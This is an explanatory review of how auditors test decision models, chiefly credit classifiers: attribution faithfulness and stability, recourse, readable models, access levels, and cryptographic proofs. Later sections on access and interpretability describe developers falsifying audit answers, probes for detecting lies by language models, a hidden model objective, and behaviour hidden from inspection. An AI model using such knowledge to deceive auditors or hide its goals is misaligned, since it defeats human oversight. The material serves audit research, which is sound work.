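A small example shows how the first two tests can conflict. A classifier adds 2 to the log-odds if an applicant has a missed payment, high credit use, or both, and adds 1 for a short time at the address. An applicant has all three. One explanation cites the missed payment, and another cites the short time at the address. Removing the missed payment changes nothing, because high credit use still adds the 2 points, while removing the short time at the address lowers the log-odds by 1. The address explanation therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness. The missed-payment explanation scores higher on sufficiency, because the missed payment alone preserves 2 of the 3 points and the short time at the address preserves only 1.

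Infidelity is a suitable test for only some explanations. In the three-input model, the weights 0.9, 1.2 and −0.1 predict every change in log-odds exactly. The attributions of 0.63, 0.48 and 0.40 do not, because removing the missed payment lowers the log-odds by 0.9, not 0.63. They still correctly divide the difference in log-odds between this applicant and the average one. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be faithful does not specify what an explanation claims about the model. Whoever runs the test has to decide that first, based on the explanation's purpose.

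For refusal notices, an auditor could take a few hundred refused applicants, reset the main factor in each notice to a value typical of narrowly approved applicants, and rescore them. Resetting the main factor should usually lower the score more than resetting another factor. In the worked example, resetting credit use lowers the score from 0.28 to 0.21, while resetting missed payments lowers it only to 0.26, so a notice that lists credit use first passes. A notice that lists missed payments first would fail, though it would pass if the test used the average applicant's values instead. As with most published tests, resetting inputs can produce combinations absent from the classifier's training data, and its scores for those may be unreliable.

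### Whether the reasons stay the same

An explanation should also be stable, so that unimportant changes don't produce new reasons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested one such change, sorting exact ages into bands, while keeping the classifier the same. The predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, depending on the setting, but between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP attributions with no change of class.

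The study also proves that, for KernelSHAP, banding the input is equivalent to explaining the same model for a slightly different person against a slightly different baseline, so the software was accurately explaining the case it had received. An auditor who wants to reproduce a lender's reasons therefore needs the inputs exactly as the lender prepared them. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from one run to the next, and in four of the six settings banding changed them no more than this ordinary variation did.

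Refitting the classifier can also change the reasons. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, fitted 20 models to each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, and ranked the inputs by their average SHAP values across many cases. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped places in more than 10% of the refits. This happened in 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% of those with 20 or more.

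These percentages exaggerate the practical problem because a single unstable pair of inputs counts against a dataset, and a dataset with many inputs has hundreds of pairs. Many swaps probably involve inputs of nearly equal importance. The rankings also describe whole datasets, not individual applicants. But a swap can change which reasons appear in a notice that has room for only two or three.

Caraker and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof that some instability is unavoidable, because no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when two correlated inputs can trade places between equally good models. Suppose income matters more in one model and the ratio of debt to income matters more in the other. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking must put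 one input ahead of the other, so the two can't be tied.

Their remedy is to average the attributions of 25 or more models and report ties, which gives up completeness but brought the rate of swaps below 1%. That works for a researcher who wants to know what matters in a dataset. A lender that decides with one model can't use it so easily, because its notices have to describe the factors that model scored. It could honestly use the averaged reasons if it also based its decisions on the average of the 25 models.

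### When methods disagree

Different methods also give different reasons for the same decision by the same model. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, that study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

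Credit data show the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings were for the whole dataset, and a correlation based on eight inputs is imprecise. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that on German credit data, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagree even about whether a value counts for or against the applicant. They agreed on several inputs, including the length and amount of the loan.

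Sarpong and Commey defend the methods by arguing that each one measures something different, so the question of which is correct usually has no answer. They want studies to report their assumptions, including the baseline and how absent inputs are treated, and they provide a ten-item checklist for doing so. The example of the refused applicant supports their view, because the results from the two baselines no longer conflict once the lender says whom it compared the applicant with. But their argument does less to defend a lender that tries several methods and sends out the most convenient reasons. An auditor should check that the lender chose its method and baseline beforehand and used them for every applicant.

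Two other responses are less satisfactory. One is to average SHAP and LIME, which the credit-risk study warns against because the average of two conflicting rankings need not reflect either method. The other, used in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model so that the explanation methods agree about it. That removes the confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong about what would happen if an applicant changed something.

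### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions for flexible models can be no better than guessing at showing how changing an input would change the output. With such a model, a positive attribution for credit use may not mean that using less credit would lower the score, though many people read it that way. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output over the baseline. A linear method gives each input only its own effect when inputs don't interact.

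If a classifier's only input is credit use, completeness requires the attribution for credit use to equal the applicant's score minus the average score, or 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20. Two such classifiers could both have an average score of 0.08 and give this applicant 0.28, but near the applicant's current level of credit use, using less credit could lower the score in the first and raise it in the second. The attribution would be 0.20 in both cases, so the applicant couldn't tell from it whether to use more or less credit.

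In general, suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near an applicant. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when one description or the other is true, taken for the least favourable model that fits it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for any rule that relies only on the attribution. Tossing a coin achieves equality. The proof requires a class of models that can bend freely away from the applicant, as neural networks can, and a baseline that includes cases outside the applicant's neighbourhood.

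A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers tested real networks. They used five datasets of ordinary records, including credit approvals, and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 cases. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the slope at the applicant's position, sometimes did much better on the ordinary records, but no method did well on images.

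Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for some classifiers, Shapley values give more importance to inputs that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. The result does not establish how common such classifiers are in lending.

Defenders have good replies to parts of this criticism. If a model is linear, as the three-input model is in log-odds, all the methods identify the direction correctly. A method that divides up a difference from a baseline isn't meant to predict what happens after a change. Shares that add up to the whole are also useful in a notice that has to account for an applicant's shortfall. But the criticism applies fully when a lender uses those shares to tell people how to improve.

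For that purpose Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs and rescoring, which black-box access allows. They consider how many random trials would detect a model whose output moves by more than 1% when an input changes by up to 5%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. With n trials the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ for a single input, so five trials give 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A lender can easily run five trials on each input for every refused applicant, but checking all the combinations of inputs is much harder.

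### Whether explanations help people decide or object

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person reading it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with help from an AI system. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy at detecting deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. According to the study, explanations help when they contain information that people lack and can use, and those in the second task contained very little. Loan officers who already see an applicant's whole file might gain little from a list of the inputs that mattered most.

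More persuasive writing doesn't fix this. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weak evidence of harm, but it gives a lender no reason to make its explanations more persuasive.

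Another kind of explanation, a statement about bias, may have more effect. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI system, and with an AI system plus a statement about bias. The study reports fairer decisions with the statements, but the researchers chose the levels of bias in them with a random number generator. The experiment therefore shows how people react to being told about bias, but not whether a real system could measure the bias in one decision accurately enough.

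Refused applicants have a different need from reviewers, because they may want to show that the decision was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant whose refusal letter blames a short credit history and high debts. She understands the reasons but cannot show that they are mistaken. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited use for challenging a decision. Counterfactuals show people how to meet the lender's standard next time, but someone contesting a refusal needs evidence that it was unjustified.

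That criticism is right about bad rules but less convincing about bad data. No list of changes would reveal that a threshold of 0.20 refuses three good customers for every two defaulters. But applicants who are told that they would have got the loan without the missed payment know which entry to check and that correcting it would have changed the decision. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but a fairly simple experiment could test them. Researchers could plant errors in volunteers' files, give the volunteers different kinds of explanation, and count how many find the error and ask for the right correction.

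### Whether the advice still works after retraining

Applicants may take months to follow a counterfactual, and by then the lender may have a new classifier. Suppose the refused applicant cuts credit use from 80% to 42%, but the lender meanwhile refits its model and only the constant changes, from −2.6 to −2.5. The applicant would have scored just under 0.20 on the old model but scores 0.21 on the new one, so the lender refuses again. The lender would also refuse if it kept the old model but lowered the threshold to 0.15, because the applicant would then have to cut credit use below 14%.

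The advice can itself cause the model to change. If many applicants follow it by moving debts elsewhere, the kind of manipulation that lenders worry about, a refitted model will score low credit use less favourably. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proposes the standard that any change that would get someone accepted by the original model must also get them accepted by the updated one, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. Advice that lowers the risk of default is more likely to meet this standard than advice that only improves the score.

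Some methods try to produce advice that will still work under a new model, usually by recommending a larger change to leave a margin. An applicant who cut credit use to 30% would score 0.19 on the refitted model and get the loan. The drawback is that people do more than the current model requires, even though the model may never change.

Evidence for these methods is mixed. *RecourseBench* (2026) reran published experiments and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 15% of the original. For ROAR, which is designed to give advice that still works after plausible changes to the model, 36 of 72 results passed. The rates at which the advice still worked were generally close to the published ones, and most of the mismatches were in how much effort the advice required. For SNS, which looks for advice in regions where similar models agree, 17 of 36 results passed. Some failed because the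 published value was zero, which makes a percentage difference meaningless, and the overall trends for SNS supported the original claims.

An auditor can measure how often advice stops working at any lender that keeps its old advice and model versions. The auditor takes everyone who received a counterfactual last year, changes their inputs as the lender suggested, and scores them with this year's classifier and threshold. If the lender would still refuse 30% of them, it should warn applicants in its letters that the advice may expire. The lender could also promise to approve anyone who makes the suggested change within, say, six months. It would then bear the cost of changing its model during that time, and applicants could rely on the advice.

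## Inspecting the inside of the model

An auditor can test a lender's reasons and advice by submitting altered cases and comparing the scores. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters (the numbers set during fitting) and the calculations that turn the inputs into a score. How much an auditor learns this way depends mostly on the kind of classifier.

### What the parameters reveal

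A points scorecard is the easiest kind of model to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that estimates a person's risk of arrest within three years of release. An algorithm fitted this scorecard to criminal records.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Number of prior arrests | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
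| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 gives a predicted risk of 26.9%, 1 gives 50.0%, and the maximum of 4 gives 95.3%. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds. The items allow only 18 combinations of answers, so an auditor can list every decision the scorecard could produce at a given threshold. For example, if a parole board acts at 50%, someone with no other points is at the threshold the day before their 25th birthday and at 26.9% the day after. The auditor can work this out from the parameters alone, but needs outcome data to check whether half of the people with one point are later arrested.

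A small decision tree is almost as easy to read. Rudin's best-known example is a rule list, a simple kind of tree that asks its questions in a fixed order and stops at the first yes. An algorithm called CORELS fitted it to the Broward County records that ProPublica had used. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
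- anyone with more than three prior offences.

An auditor can tell just by reading this list that it uses sex. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences.

A tree also limits the effect of changing the threshold. Suppose the lender's tree sorts applicants into four groups, with scores of 0.04, 0.12, 0.24 and 0.45. Every threshold above 0.12 and up to 0.24, such as 0.15 or 0.20, gives the same decisions.

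An auditor can read an ensemble of hundreds of trees one tree at a time, but not as a whole. For example, an auditor could follow one welfare recipient through all 500 of Rotterdam's trees and add up the values exactly. The model file also shows which inputs the trees test. If no tree tests nationality, for example, an auditor can rule out its direct effect on the score without scoring anybody. An auditor may also find inputs that raise suspicion. Rotterdam's inputs included language skills, and Lighthouse Reports cites a finding by the Netherlands Institute of Human Rights that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin.

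Because the inputs interact, it is much harder to tell from the file how any one of them changes the score. The journalists therefore tested all 315 inputs by running the model. They also built profiles, such as a mother short of money, and found that the score rose further when the person was also young and spoke poor Dutch.

An auditor can read an explainable boosting machine as one graph for each input or chosen pair of inputs, even if the model contains thousands of trees. Each tree tests only one input or one of those pairs. Software can therefore add up all the trees that test only income and draw a single curve showing how income changes the log-odds.

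Reading the parameters of a neural network reveals very little. The network passes its inputs through layers of units, and each unit applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A network with five inputs and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units has 865 parameters, and typically none of them stands for a recognisable fact about the applicant. An auditor can confirm the inputs and recompute any score, but can't tell from the parameters why someone scored 0.23. A language model that scores application letters has billions of parameters, and because its input can be any text, even the list of inputs is uninformative.

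Some new credit models have parameters that contain nothing about the lender. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested networks that their developers had already trained, mostly on artificial tables. The lender supplies its records of past borrowers along with each new applicant, and the network predicts from both without being refitted. The parameters can be identical at every lender, so an auditor also needs the exact table of borrowers that the lender supplied.

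### The case for models people can read

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read rather than explain unreadable ones afterwards. A separate explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, the organisation could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

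Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting the data, which a readable model made easier, brought much larger gains.

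Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, yet its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of the three-line rule list. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one mistake. COMPAS also doesn't factor in how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, though they would see it immediately in a readable model.

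According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it. They can't read it now because it is a trade secret, and few customers would pay a licence fee for a three-line model that anyone could copy. She therefore suggests a rule against deploying an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce unreadable models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. The weaker rule may be more practical because it gives auditors a figure to check and leaves room to argue about whether a small loss of accuracy matters.

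### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The best modern readable models lose little or no accuracy on many datasets. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), explainable boosting machines had an average AUC of 0.919 across 40 datasets, and two kinds of boosted trees had 0.917. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.843 for the same readable method and 0.844 for the best alternative. The readable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the alternative took about 19 minutes.

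Readable models appear to perform worse at credit scoring. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles gained 3 to 5 AUC points. Baesens and colleagues compared methods on six credit datasets after reducing the share of defaulters to 15%. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.716, boosted trees 0.770 and the best pre-trained network 0.783. Out of 100 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, boosted trees would rank about five more correctly than logistic regression.

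That gap is large enough to matter to a lender, but it doesn't show that a readable model has to be less accurate. Basic logistic regression gives each input a straight-line effect on the log-odds. An explainable boosting machine can fit curves, but Baesens and colleagues did not include one among their 33 methods. They also found that the most accurate network underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. A lender that switched to the network and kept its threshold at 0.20 would accept riskier applicants than it intended unless it recalibrated the scores.

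The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model can also vary greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and boosted trees 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.358 and 0.974, though a single decision tree, which is also readable, reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. A lender that has tried only logistic regression therefore can't claim that readable models are too inaccurate for its data.

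A complex model is not necessarily accurate. Rotterdam's fraud detection model used 500 decision trees, but according to the city's own documents, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random.

Still, *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that even readable models, such as rule lists, trees and additive models, become harder to follow as they grow. An explainable boosting machine with Rotterdam's 315 inputs would produce at least 315 graphs, which few people would study. More compact models predict less well. In the 40-dataset comparison, two methods that limit a model's complexity trailed the best performers by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points.

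### What a readable model leaves open

Anyone can read the three-line rule list, but most of the questions an audit has to answer remain. The list doesn't mention race, but it depends heavily on prior offences, and a person's record partly reflects how closely police watched their neighbourhood. An auditor can see from the rules that prior offences need checking as a proxy for race, but measuring their effect requires data on who has which record.

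The rule also predicts arrests, not crimes, so it can reproduce the same bias in policing that may explain the COMPAS figures. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that favours readable models, acknowledges that bias in the labels or variables is a challenge for any method.

The threshold is harder to see. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

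where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. This formula counts a false alarm and a missed arrest as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 0.50, although nothing in the three lines mentions one. The cost estimates that Chouldechova cites would imply a much lower threshold. An auditor could approve every line of the list and never notice this choice.

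An unreadable model can have the same faults in a less visible form, so these faults are not reasons to prefer one. Rudin claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in a readable model, and the rule about 19-year-old men supports that. But a lender that publishes a scorecard still has to defend the scorecard's inputs, definition of default and threshold.

### How much access auditors need

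What an auditor can learn about an unreadable or secret model depends on the access the organisation grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for cases the auditor submits | Testing whether removing a missed payment reverses a refusal |
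| Grey-box | Some internal information | Seeing the 0.23 behind a system that normally returns only "refuse" |
| White-box | All parameters and internal calculations, and permission to train the model further | Listing every input that the trees test |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Learning what the developers counted as a default |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for an audit. A system can have too many possible inputs to test, and an auditor who sees only the final output can't examine the system's parts separately. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

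Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, because only the finished model, not the data or code behind it, is direct evidence of how the system behaves. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and expose less of the developer's proprietary information. But Cen and Alur agree that some questions need more access, so the disagreement is mainly over how much should be routine. An auditor can learn a lot about a credit model with a dozen inputs by running many queries. The case for deeper access is stronger when the model takes free text as input.

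Companies resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy statute does not require businesses to reveal them in risk assessments. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. An auditor who sees exact scores can already work out the weights of a logistic regression. For larger models, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers while preventing them from copying the parameters.

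Releasing training data also raises a privacy problem because it contains other people's records. Rotterdam refused to release its data for this reason and sent charts of each input instead. The web page with the charts turned out to contain the underlying records, without names. A secure room where an approved auditor could work on the data would have been safer for welfare recipients and more useful for the audit.

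*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) summarises the level of access that different auditors usually have. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and campaigners typically have only black-box access. Of the dozens of cities that Lighthouse Reports contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model, code and technical documents.

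### What extra access buys

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures the value of access in three simulated audits. In each, a neural network called a probe served as the auditor and learned to answer the audit question from the information it received. The researchers varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. They then trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested it on 253 others.

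| Change in the auditor's resources | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| More queries, from 4 up to 100, for probes of at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Deeper access, from predictions to hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.04 means the estimate is off by four percentage points. Queries helped more than access because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. The auditor already sees the outputs and mainly needs more of them.

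The second task was to catch falsified answers. The auditor submitted a case, and a dishonest developer returned the classifier's response to a different case. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar case for which the classifier made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They measured success by AUC, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

With predictions alone, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Averaged across query counts and probe sizes, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, for an average of roughly 0.69. This is well above chance but far from reliable. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retained details of the submitted case that later layers had lost.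 More queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

This suggests that a lender's auditor should ask for more queries to measure a gap between groups, and for access to the model's internals if the lender might falsify its answers. But the experiments used small classifiers with five inputs each and only artificial data, and a real auditor would rarely have a thousand similar classifiers with known answers for training a probe. The reductions in the table also come from the best of 64 runs for each setting, so an ordinary run would do worse. However, Goyal and colleagues point out that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. Their finding that access matters more for some questions than others is more likely to hold for real lenders than the exact figures are.

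### What interpretability methods can establish

Researchers also use probes to find out what a neural network represents internally. Suppose the lender scores application letters with a language model, and an auditor suspects that it penalises older applicants. The auditor can investigate in four steps:

1. Run letters from people of known age through the model and record the activity in one hidden layer.
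2. Train a small classifier to predict age from that activity.
3. Test it on letters that it has not seen.
4. Alter the activity to remove the information about age, rescore the letters and count how many decisions change.

The first three steps can show only that the layer contains information about age, which the model may not use. The fourth step tests whether the score depends on that information, though the alteration may disturb other information as well. As a simpler black-box test, the auditor can remove the clues to age from the letters themselves, rescore them, and compare the two results.

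In their third task, Goyal and colleagues tested how well probes generalise. They trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, a probe trained on 3,000 replies and their word probabilities, but no hidden layers, scored 0.90 on the same scale as before. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised this to 0.98. A probe trained with that layer on only 100 replies scored 0.92, so access to the hidden layer partly made up for a lack of data.

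The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie they did no better than guessing for two of the models. The training lies came from models that the researchers had instructed to lie, so the probes may have learned traces of the instruction. An auditor who builds a probe to detect one improper reason for a decision therefore can't assume that it will detect another.

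Earlier results that Goyal and colleagues cite are also mixed. In a 2025 exercise, a team with access to a language model's parameters and training data uncovered an objective that the model's developers had hidden, while a team with only black-box access did not. But another study found that deception probes with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than black-box ones.

A different approach is to build the network so that people can read parts of it. *XNNTab* adds a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a hidden layer's activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. Its F1 scores were within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network's on all seven datasets. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes a network that shows each input's separate effect and performs about as well as a comparable network that people can't read. These results are promising for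 lenders willing to replace their model, but they measure accuracy, so an auditor would still have to check whether the descriptions of the features are correct.

Current methods can give good evidence that a neural classifier's score depends on a particular piece of information, but they can't yet list every reason for a refusal. Failing to find an improper reason is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Theory also shows that a developer can hide some behaviour so well that no practical inspection will find it.

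### Reasons that are not in the model

The files from Rotterdam showed that the city's definition of fraud included honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The code treated the top 10 percent of scores as high-risk, and it contained a script to test whether groups defined by gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented there. The city's handbook didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The journalists couldn't tell from any of this why officials had counted honest mistakes as fraud or settled on 10 percent.

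Cen and Alur give a similar example from Facebook. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. An auditor with the code would have seen the weight and could have asked for a justification, but would not have found one in the code. Cen and Alur note that the trained model alone does not reveal its developers' reasoning, and that intent is a factor in culpability under much of American law.

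Two lenders could use identical classifiers and the same definition of default and threshold of 0.20. One might have chosen the definition and threshold after estimating the harm of each kind of mistake, and the other might have copied them from a competitor. An auditor with full access to both models would find no difference between them. To learn the reasons for the choices, the auditor would have to look in the lenders' documents and ask the people who made the choices.

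## Confirming that the audited system is the one in use

An auditor with full access to a lender's classifier could still be studying the wrong system, because the model, threshold or records they receive may differ from the ones used to decide real applications. Sometimes this is unintentional. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before polling places use it, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) notes that officials have often run newer, uncertified versions because of pressure to add functions or fix bugs. An operator that expects to fail an audit also has a motive to present a better system than the one it uses. In either case, the auditor needs evidence that connects the audited system to the decisions people received.

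### Replaying live decisions

The most direct safeguard is to replay a sample of live decisions, taking the cases and outcomes from more than one source:

1. Establish how many decisions the lender made from a separate record, such as application numbers or loans paid out.
2. Draw cases at random after the lender has sent out its decisions.
3. Obtain the letter or payment that each applicant received.
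4. Replay each case with the classifier and threshold under audit, and compare the result with the letter or payment.

A small sample can expose a wrong threshold. If the lender told the auditor that its threshold was 0.20 but used 0.30, then out of 10,000 applicants it would have accepted 700 whom the replay refuses. With 7% of cases mismatched, a random sample of 42 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. A random sample of 36 would probably be enough to detect a substitute classifier that had identical error rates but decided 8% of applicants differently.

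A replay that finds no mismatches covers only the period sampled. The lender could change its threshold the next day, so the auditor has to keep drawing new cases. The auditor also needs permission to run the model.

### Collecting results from the people affected

An auditor without that permission can recruit past applicants and collect their decision letters. It then includes their cases among those it submits to the lender and compares the lender's answers with the letters. The auditor can be a group of users rather than an official body, as in the collaborative audits that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes.

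An auditor who checked twenty randomly chosen applicants would have an 88% chance of finding a discrepancy if one in ten of the lender's answers differed from its real decisions, but only an 18% chance if one in a hundred did.

Volunteers are rarely a random sample, since people who were refused have more reason to come forward. This bias would badly distort an estimate of the refusal rate, but it does less harm here because the auditor compares two answers about the same person. Still, refused volunteers can't reveal a discrepancy that affects only accepted applicants. A mismatch may also have an innocent cause, such as a credit file that has changed since the decision.

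### Fixing the rule in advance

Kroll and his co-authors proposed using cryptography to show that an organisation applied one rule to everybody, even if the rule stays secret. The first tool is a commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The lender could make one like this:

1. It writes "threshold 0.20, classifier version 7", followed by a long random number.
2. It puts the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters.
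3. It publishes the string, with a date, before the first application arrives.
4. In a later dispute, it gives the auditor the text and the random number, and the auditor repeats the calculation.

If the lender had changed 0.20 to 0.25, the string would not match, and nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces the same string. Without the random number, a competitor could find the threshold by hashing the same sentence with every value from 0.01 to 0.99 until one matched. The lender would hash the model file in the same way to cover the classifier.

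A commitment proves that the rule existed on the date of publication and has not changed since, so the lender can't have designed it around a particular applicant. It doesn't prove that the lender used the rule. The lender might also refuse to reveal what it committed to, or might have committed to nonsense. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could punish either and assume the worst about the missing information.

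The auditor and the lender can also use commitments to choose the sample for a replay together. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines which cases to draw. Neither can steer the choice as long as both must reveal the numbers they committed to.

### Proving a decision without revealing the rule

The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove to a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the lender has committed to an applicant's score of 0.23 and to its threshold of 0.20, and wants to prove that the score reaches the threshold while keeping both numbers secret. The difference is 3 hundredths.

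1. The lender writes 3 as seven binary digits, 0000011, and commits to each digit.
2. It proves that every committed digit is either 0 or 1, without showing which.
3. The checker adds up the commitments, which some types allow without opening them, and confirms that the threshold plus the number in the digits equals the score.

Seven binary digits can represent only numbers from 0 to 127, so the score can't be below the threshold. For an applicant who scored 0.17, the difference would be −3, and no set of digits would pass the third step.

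The lender must also prove that the score came from its classifier. Kroll and his co-authors describe separate cryptographic commitments to the decision policy, the inputs and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the policy, applied to those inputs, gives that outcome. If every applicant's proof refers to the same published policy commitment, all applicants can confirm that the lender judged them by the same policy. The method can also prove properties of the policy, for instance that an applicant's score would have been the same with the gender reversed.

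Zero-knowledge proofs add little for a regulator that may inspect the classifier in confidence, since it can open the commitment and rerun the decisions. They are more useful to applicants and the public, who will never see the model.

### Proving that live decisions meet a fairness test

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) combines these tools with random sampling. The lender first commits to its model and thresholds, and proves that they meet a fairness limit on reference data. Each applicant then sends the auditor a hash of the application and the decision, which reveals neither. At the audit, the lender proves that the gap between two groups' approval rates across all its recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor draws an equal number of decisions at random from each group, and the lender proves that each one came from the committed model and matches the applicant's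 hash.

If the gap the lender proves differs by ε from the gap it would have shown by using the committed model and true records, the sample catches this with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

where ν is the number of decisions checked per group. Checking 600 per group gives about a 95% chance of catching a difference of one percentage point. Franzese and colleagues checked 7,600 decisions in total, which took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop for logistic regression. Each applicant's part took about a quarter of a second.

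Their method sets a separate threshold for each group, which an American lender probably couldn't do for race or sex. It could commit to the same threshold for both groups, but it would then have to pass the test without adjusting thresholds by group. The invented lender's refusal rates differ by 15.6 points, so it would narrowly fail if the limit were 15.

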